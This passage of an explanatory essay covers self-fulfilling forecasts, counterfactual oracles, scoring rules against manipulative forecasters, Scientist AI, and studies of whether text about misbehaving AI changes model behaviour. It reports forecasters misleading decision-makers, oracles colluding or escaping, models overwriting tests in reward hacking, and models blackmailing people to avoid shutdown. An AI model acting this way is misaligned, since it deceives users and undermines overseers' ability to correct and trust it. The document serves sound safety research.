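A forecaster can reach a fixed point without being rewarded for influence if it is retrained with the latest outcomes treated as given, or if it is updated in small steps that ignore the forecast's effect. Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets, in which traders bet on what will happen, also end up near a fixed point if each trader is too small to move the market's forecast much.

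These methods don't search for the most predictable outcome, but they can still reach a harmful one. If the newspaper starts with a forecast of 50% and keeps replacing it with the probability that results, it ends at 10%, but if it starts at 70%, it ends at 90%. The starting point determines whether the bank will probably survive, even though nobody chose it for that reason.

Boeken and colleagues offer a way to grade the forecaster only on its own mistakes, measured by the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. Nobody can observe the true probability, but one can estimate the squared gap if the forecaster gives the same forecast f in n similar cases. If the event happens in a share s of them, the estimate is

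(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The subtraction removes the part of the gap that chance alone would produce. If the forecast is 95% for each of 100 banks and 93 fail, the estimate is 0.0004 − 0.00066, or about −0.0003. An individual estimate can be negative, but the estimates average zero when the forecast is accurate. In the two-report example, both 50% and 95% carry an average penalty of zero, so the forecaster gains nothing by making failure more certain.

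This method requires at least two similar cases that respond to the same forecast, and many more for a reliable grade, so it doesn't help with a single epidemic. It also doesn't determine which of the two accurate forecasts to publish.

### Grading answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle gets a reward only when its answer has had no chance to influence anyone. It works like this:

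- The oracle gives an answer, and a random device decides whether to hide it.
- Usually the device doesn't hide it. The oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
- Occasionally the device does hide it. An automatic system waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule.

The oracle can't increase its reward by manipulating readers, because the reward is always zero when anyone reads its answer. Its best answer is therefore its honest estimate of what would happen if nobody read it. That estimate is a private prediction even if people go on to read it.

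Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would have been without one, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones. For a company that would have made 6 without a forecast, it learned to answer 6, and the company made 7.8 when that answer was published. An accurate public forecast would have been 10.5.

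Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, because anyone reading it knows that it has been read. This is a good objection for an investor who needs to know the company's actual profit, but it is weaker for warnings. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want forecasts that fail because someone acts on them. In the epidemic example, a counterfactual oracle would tell the town that 60% of residents will catch the disease if the oracle gives no warning, which is a good reason to take precautions.

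#### Rare lessons and second opinions

The oracle learns only from hidden answers. If the device hides 1% of them, the oracle needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples, and users get no answer to those 1,000 questions. Hiding more answers speeds up learning but makes the oracle less useful. The design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids this trade-off by hiding answers only in the system's internal model of the world. Users then receive every answer, but nobody can check that part of the model against what happens when an answer stays hidden.

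People who need an answer that has been hidden may ask again. If they put the same question to a second oracle and act on its answer, the automatic system will grade the first oracle on an outcome that a forecast influenced. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again after an answer is hidden, but this rule may be hard to enforce when the question is urgent.

Several oracles can cause this problem even if everyone follows the rules. Rubi and Johannes imagine two AI companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own answer but accounts for the effect of the other's. In the profits example, suppose investors react in the same way to whichever forecast they see. If the second oracle is going to answer 6, the first should answer 7.8. The second should then answer 8.88, and so on until both answer 10.5, the fixed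 point that each was meant to ignore. Where there are several fixed points, the oracles could settle on a harmful one.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes that an oracle would probably have to predict a world with no powerful AI systems in it. That would remove the influence of other oracles, but the answers would be of little use to someone asking about an economy that depends on AI. Developers also couldn't train the oracle by hiding some of its answers, because the other systems would still exist.

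Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose limiting the oracle to a short list of answers that are unlikely to help it escape. Two such oracles could still collude by each giving a harmless half of a dangerous message. A short list also does little to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, since answering "yes" when asked whether a bank will fail may be enough to start a run on it.

### Forecasts for each possible decision

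When a forecast affects the outcome only through someone's decision, the forecaster can avoid the fixed-point problem by predicting what would follow from each option. But the forecaster can then gain in a new way, by influencing which option the person chooses. This is a central difficulty for decision markets, in which people bet on what each option would lead to and a decision-maker uses the resulting forecasts to choose. Bets on the rejected options can't be settled by results, because nobody sees what those options would have led to.

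Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. In a medical version, half of patients recover with drug A and a quarter with drug B. If the forecaster reports these rates honestly, the hospital chooses A and the expected squared error is 0.25. If it reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the hospital chooses B and the expected squared error falls to about 0.19. The forecaster gets a better score, half as many patients recover, and nobody discovers that the figure for A was false. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule for a single forecaster can guarantee honesty unless the rule itself treats some outcomes as better than others.

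#### Choosing at random

Yiling Chen and co-authors showed in 2011 that choosing at random can restore the incentive to forecast honestly. Suppose the hospital uses the drug that looks better 90% of the time and the other drug 10% of the time. It then sets the forecaster's penalty to the squared error for the drug it used, divided by the probability of choosing that drug. An error on the less likely drug counts nine times as much as the same error on the other, but the hospital is one-ninth as likely to observe it. The probabilities cancel, so the expected penalty is the sum of the squared errors for both drugs.

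With honest forecasts, this sum is 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44. If the forecaster reports 20% for A, its expected error for A rises to 0.34 and the sum rises to 0.53, whichever drug the hospital favours, so the forecaster no longer gains by influencing the choice.

The drawback is that one patient in ten gets the worse drug. The hospital could reduce this to one in a hundred, but it would then have to multiply the forecast errors in those rare cases by 100, and it would need many more cases to grade the forecaster reliably. Hudson adds that people may not know exactly how likely they are to choose each option, and that they can't credibly promise to take a disastrous action even once in a million decisions.

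One could instead reward the forecaster for good results, such as each patient who recovers. The forecaster would then gain by guiding the hospital to drug A, but it could do so equally well by reporting 90% for A and 10% for B, even if those figures were wrong. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a small reward for accuracy corrects this if the options differ enough in value. The decision-maker still has to put a value on every outcome in advance. That may be easy for a hospital choosing between two drugs, but one attraction of an oracle was that it avoided this task on a larger scale.

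### Forecasters who compete

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and score each one on how much better it does than the others. A more predictable outcome then helps them all equally, so the benefit cancels out.

Suppose the hospital goes by the more optimistic forecast for each drug, and two forecasters both report 20% for drug A and 25% for drug B. The hospital chooses B and each forecaster scores zero. If one of them changes its forecast for A to the true 50%, the hospital chooses A. The honest forecaster's expected error is then 0.25 and its rival's is 0.34, so the honest forecaster wins by 0.09. A forecaster also loses by overstating a drug's chances. If it reports 60% for B, the hospital chooses B, and a rival that reports the true 25% wins by 0.12.

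Hudson proved a result about zero-sum scoring for forecasters who all know the true probabilities. When none of them can gain by changing its own forecasts, the decision-maker always ends up with the best option and an honest forecast for it, without having to choose at random. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to get this kind of honesty by accident. The forecasts for rejected options may still be wrong. To make those honest too, the decision-maker can choose at random, but only among options that are acceptable anyway.

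#### A test in a toy environment

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A simulated decision-maker chose actions based on the forecasts, with some randomness. The training calculation deliberately included each forecast's effect on that choice, so ordinary training rewarded manipulation.

Under ordinary training, forecasts for the action taken became very accurate, but accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Hudson also applied zero-sum training to models that had already learned to manipulate. One version, which used two slightly different forecasts from the same model, removed the manipulation faster and more fully than taking away the reward for it did.

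#### Unequal knowledge and collusion

The proofs assume that the forecasters have the same information. Suppose the second forecaster wrongly believes that drug B helps 45% of patients, and the hospital averages the two forecasts. If the first forecaster is honest, the averages are 50% for A and 35% for B, the hospital chooses A, and both forecasters score zero. But if the first forecaster reports 10% for A, the average for A falls to 30%. The hospital then chooses B, and the first forecaster wins by 0.04 because its forecast for B is more accurate. In the simulation, forecasters that disagreed slightly didn't become dishonest, but larger gaps in knowledge could be a bigger problem.

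The two forecasters could also collude. If both give the same false figures, each scores zero, just as it would if both were honest, so neither loses anything by colluding, although either could gain by breaking the agreement. Two forecasters that had some other reason to favor drug B might therefore keep to the agreement, especially if they were copies of one model and behaved alike. Hudson's simulated models had no such outside goal, so the experiments didn't test this. Adding more forecasters doesn't always help. If the hospital averages three or more forecasts, a single honest forecast may not be enough to change the hospital's choice, and the false figures can persist.

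### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose Scientist AI, a system built around a forecaster with no goals. The system would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. They recognise that performativity could undermine this. A system rewarded for long-term accuracy might make the world more predictable, and even one that only tried to be correct might be free to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts.

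*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later overview, describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, and proposes limiting the last two. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) then sets out the requirements in mathematical detail. It separates the system into a Predictor, which estimates probabilities, and a Scaffold, ordinary code that determines what to publish.

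The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data that distinguishes established facts from claims that somebody made, so that it learns to estimate whether a claim is true instead of imitating the people who make it. The main rule for training, consequence-invariance, is that no reward, update or choice between versions may depend on what happened, or might happen, because of the Predictor's answers. The rule is meant to ensure that the Predictor never gains from making its own predictions come true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the research organisation behind the project, compares the danger to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then, playing for Brazil, loses on purpose.

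The Predictor can still estimate the effects of its own answers when queried. In the bank example, the Scaffold would query the Predictor for the probability of failure if it publishes 50%, if it publishes 95%, and so on. It would find that either figure would be accurate if published. It would then choose between them by written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. If no forecast would be accurate once published, it could publish the one that came closest. It could also withhold an answer if the Predictor estimated that publishing would raise the risk of some listed harm too far above the risk without an answer.

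A written rule that picks a forecast of 50% over one of 95% because fewer banks would fail still steers the outcome, and somebody has to decide which harms to count. But people can read the rule and argue about it, which they can't do with a preference hidden in a neural network.

#### What the safety proof assumes

Bengio and colleagues proved an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training error, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. For illustration, if one in a million Predictors were dangerous and training raised that share at most a hundredfold, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that both quantities should be small but haven't measured either in a working system.

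The argument that dangerous Predictors are rare applies to harms that would require many coordinated errors or very large ones. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, and a single mistaken forecast could start a bank run. It also leaves open how safe several such Predictors would be together, a situation that caused problems for counterfactual oracles.

Consequence-invariance may also be hard to maintain over time. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to record the effects of published forecasts and include them in the data for a later Predictor, which seems necessary to keep the system up to date. But if a company then kept whichever Predictor's forecasts had come true most often, it would again be selecting for influence. The rule forbids this within a training run, but customers could have the same effect by choosing between rival companies' forecasters.

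#### Taking away the choice

Heitzig proposes replacing the Scaffold's choice between accurate forecasts with a mathematical rule. The oracle would report a range instead of a single figure. In his example, investors and staff react to a forecast of a start-up's chance of success, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each prove accurate. With no forecast, the chance is 40%.

The rule starts from that 40%. If the oracle published 40%, the chance would fall to about 31%. Publishing 31% would lower it to about 23%, and repeating this process leads to 10%. When Heitzig restricts answers to unbroken ranges, the rule therefore gives 10% to 40%. The oracle has no choice about its answer, and whatever figure in the range people settle on, the resulting chance will also lie within it. However, the oracle can't calculate the range without knowing how people would react to forecasts that nobody has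 published.

A fixed rule can still make things worse for the people concerned. Under the reactions that Heitzig assumes, announcing 10% to 40% would lower the start-up's chance of success from 40% to about 22%. He also considers announcing a wider range that includes every forecast that could come true, in this case 10% to 90%. That would leave the chance at about 41% but tell the founder very little. Heitzig leaves open which rule is better, so somebody has to choose one before the oracle can answer.

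## Do predictions about AI change how AI systems behave?

In experiments, predictions about AI can change how AI systems behave. Language models trained on many documents about AI systems that cheat or deceive have sometimes behaved worse, and models trained on accounts of well-behaved AI have often behaved better. But later training usually weakens these effects, and nobody has shown that ordinary writing about the dangers of AI made a released model misbehave.

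The suspected loop starts with pretraining, when a company trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Some of that text is about AI, including science fiction, news reports and safety researchers' forecasts. In post-training, the company turns the model into an assistant, for instance by giving it examples of good answers and rewarding it for producing more. A model that has learned from its training text that AI systems deceive people may deceive people itself when told it is an AI. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out this idea in 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what an AI's developers or users want. Turner called the problem "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

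A forecast of a bank run can cause one only if depositors believe it, but a forecast about an AI's behavior could change that behavior through the AI's training data, even if nobody believed the forecast.

### Documents about cheating

Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested the idea on the company's models in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as rewriting a test so that a faulty program passes. They generated one set of documents describing the model Claude as prone to reward hacking (150 million tokens, which are words or parts of words) and another describing it as never doing so (92 million tokens). Neither set contained examples of the behaviour.

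In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7% of responses to 9.1% after training on the first set, and fell to 3.5% after training on the second. Another model, Haiku, showed a similar pattern. Two other models responded as expected to only one of the sets. Serious cheating remained rare. Haiku tried to overwrite the tests for its code in 0.09% of cases after training on the first set, compared with 0.02% without that training.

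Realistic post-training removed the increase in test overwriting and nearly all of the increase in deception. Small increases in milder behaviour, such as flattering users' political views, sometimes remained. Hu and colleagues tried each type of post-training separately and expect that using several in sequence, as companies do, would weaken the effects further.

However, post-training may hide a tendency without removing it. In another experiment, models showed very little reward-seeking behavior after they were trained to be helpful. When the researchers then rewarded them for cheating, the models trained on the first set of documents became much more reward-seeking than the others.

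### Varying the text from the start

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One received ordinary web text, and another received the same text with nearly everything about AI removed. For a third model, the researchers added invented documents about AI behaving badly, and for a fourth, invented documents about AI behaving well. The added documents made up about 1% of each model's training text.

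The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a good and a bad action. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The remaining questions were held out, so they had no documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The last column shows the results on the covered questions when the models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

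| Training text | Covered questions | Held-out questions | Covered questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Random answers would give 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that the model had learned to behave badly. The effect was much clearer when the researchers added the bad examples only at the end of pretraining. That model chose the bad action 74% of the time on covered questions and 68% on held-out ones. After post-training, it still chose the bad action 43% of the time on covered questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

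The model that had received bad examples throughout did better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in later training. If so, some warnings about AI could be self-defeating, helping to prevent the behaviour they describe. But the team trained only one model on each mixture, so the result could be due to chance.

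Comparing the first model with the one trained without AI text gives the best evidence about the effect of ordinary writing, because this comparison involves no invented documents. But the filter removed favourable and neutral writing about AI, and stories about hostile non-human minds, as well as gloomy forecasts, so the drop from 45% to 31% can't be attributed to the missing forecasts alone.

### Larger models and conflicting results

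In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, a second on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason through math and coding problems, with no safety training.

On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more varied conversations, the good and bad documents had similar effects, and the copies trained on them both behaved at least as well as the third. When the copies carried out tasks as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that making AI failures more prominent in the training text may matter more than whether the AI in each document behaves well.

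Anthropic got a more encouraging result two months later. Its earlier models had sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that safety training had mostly covered conversations, so models acting on their own fell back on expectations from pretraining. They thought these most likely came from science fiction. In one test, Claude behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name, which suggests that safety training had attached good behaviour partly to the character called Claude.

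They then trained a model on stories about admirable AI and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of training on the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm.

The Next Web's headline *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) goes further than the evidence. Anthropic didn't train a version of Claude without such stories. Its experiment shows that stories about good AI can reduce blackmail, but they might do that whatever caused the blackmail.

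The difference between the two companies' results may come from their later training. Anthropic's pushed in the same direction as its documents, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to technical problems. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when later training pushes against the documents. The researchers trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers who assign crews to ships according to a charter, even when another crew would be cheaper. They then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice.

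When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when 164 of the practice examples favoured the cheaper crew over the charter. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change. Documents favouring profit were also easy to override, which suggests that a small amount of later training might counteract bad descriptions of AI as well as good ones. However, the task was simple, and most conditions had only one training run.

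### Removing, adding or marking text

Removing text about AI from a model's training data withholds a forecast from the model but not from people. In Tice and colleagues' study, this hardly affected general ability, with an average score of 48% on seven standard tests, compared with 49% for the model trained on ordinary text. But it discarded 9% of the pretraining data and left the model with little knowledge of AI risks. The filtered model also scored higher on personality tests for traits such as manipulativeness, probably because it had too little information about how an AI should behave and answered closer to random. A model without this knowledge would also be less useful to people studying the risks, and one with web access could still find the missing text.

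Removing a narrower set of text would have fewer drawbacks. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers might still leave out details of how they monitor a model's reasoning, because those details could help the model detect when it is being monitored. The timing may matter too. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied removing and rephrasing harmful text in general. With a standard way of generating answers, starting these interventions 20% to 60% of the way through pretraining often produced more robust models than starting them at the beginning.

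In Tice and colleagues' tests, adding accounts of good behaviour worked better than removing text. Many of these accounts describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so the model still learns about the danger. Adding them only at the end of pretraining took about a tenth as much invented text and gave the same 9% rate after post-training. Scores on the general tests fell by two to four percentage points. *Frontier AI shops should be filtering and generating AI* argues for using both methods, but combining them lowered the rate only from 9% to 7%.

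The choice of stories also matters. Tice and colleagues found that general fiction about kind AI companions had much less effect than documents about the kinds of decisions in their test, whereas Anthropic's stories improved behavior even in situations they didn't describe. Anthropic's researchers don't know which features of the stories had this effect. Choosing a description for its effect also raises the same ethical question as hopeful climate models.

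*Alignment pretraining could backfire* warns that a capable model might recognise such stories as fabricated and come to distrust its makers. A reply proposes telling the model that the stories are invented and why. It cites a 2025 study in which how reliable a document's source seemed made little difference to the document's effect, though this might change as models improve.

A third option is to keep the text but mark it so the model treats it differently. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes inserting a warning tag at random points in unsafe passages. When the model later writes an answer, the software steers it away from wording likely to lead to the tag.

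In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used an invented word to mark a "quarantine" setting. They first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents saying that AI may misbehave in this setting but behaves well elsewhere. They then trained it to give dangerous advice, with the invented word in its instructions. When they left the word out, the model gave such advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model given the same instructions but not the documents. Bad behaviour on other tests fell from 41% to 17%. Harmless habits from the same training, such as answering in German, still carried over to some degree.

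But instructions that merely resembled those used in training could bring the bad behaviour back, and the method didn't work reliably in models with 30 billion or 550 billion parameters. A simpler method, training with explicit instructions to give harmful advice, worked better overall. Neither study marked forecasts about AI, so it is unclear whether marking them would stop a model from behaving as forecast.

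### Should people stop publishing warnings?

*Consider keeping your threat models private* responds to Hu and colleagues' results by advising people to limit public discussion of especially novel or catastrophic AI threats and share openly otherwise. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI escaping human control, disagrees that it should keep quiet. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that the invented documents in experiments are far more prominent than a warning in ordinary pretraining text, and that one more scenario adds very little to everything already written about AI.

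The first point applies to most of the experiments. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they used an unrealistic amount of text, and Tice and colleagues wrote thousands of documents about each covered situation. A commenter on *Alignment Pretraining* suspected that much of the effect came from the documents' similarity to the test questions. The results for held-out questions weaken this objection, but those questions had the same format and also came from writing about AI safety.

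AI Futures Project also expects post-training to matter more than pretraining, especially as companies spend more on teaching models to solve problems. OpenAI's results fit this view, as does another Anthropic experiment, in which training on just 3 million tokens of thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas cut misbehaviour in tests from 22% to about 1%.

Pretraining may still matter where post-training has gaps or its effects wear off. In their online summary of *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues report that further training on harmless material moved models back towards their earlier rates of bad choices. A company that customises a model for an unrelated task could therefore revive a tendency that post-training had suppressed.

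Even if warnings about AI do affect models, asking people to stop writing them is a poor remedy, because it would also deprive the public and governments of the warnings. The companies that choose the training data can remove or mark them instead. Website owners can try to block the programs that collect training data, though a commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* who recommends this admits that no method is foolproof. Safety researchers need the warnings too. Tice and colleagues based their test questions on published writing about AI risk, including one about an AI designing its successor, which came from *AI 2027*.
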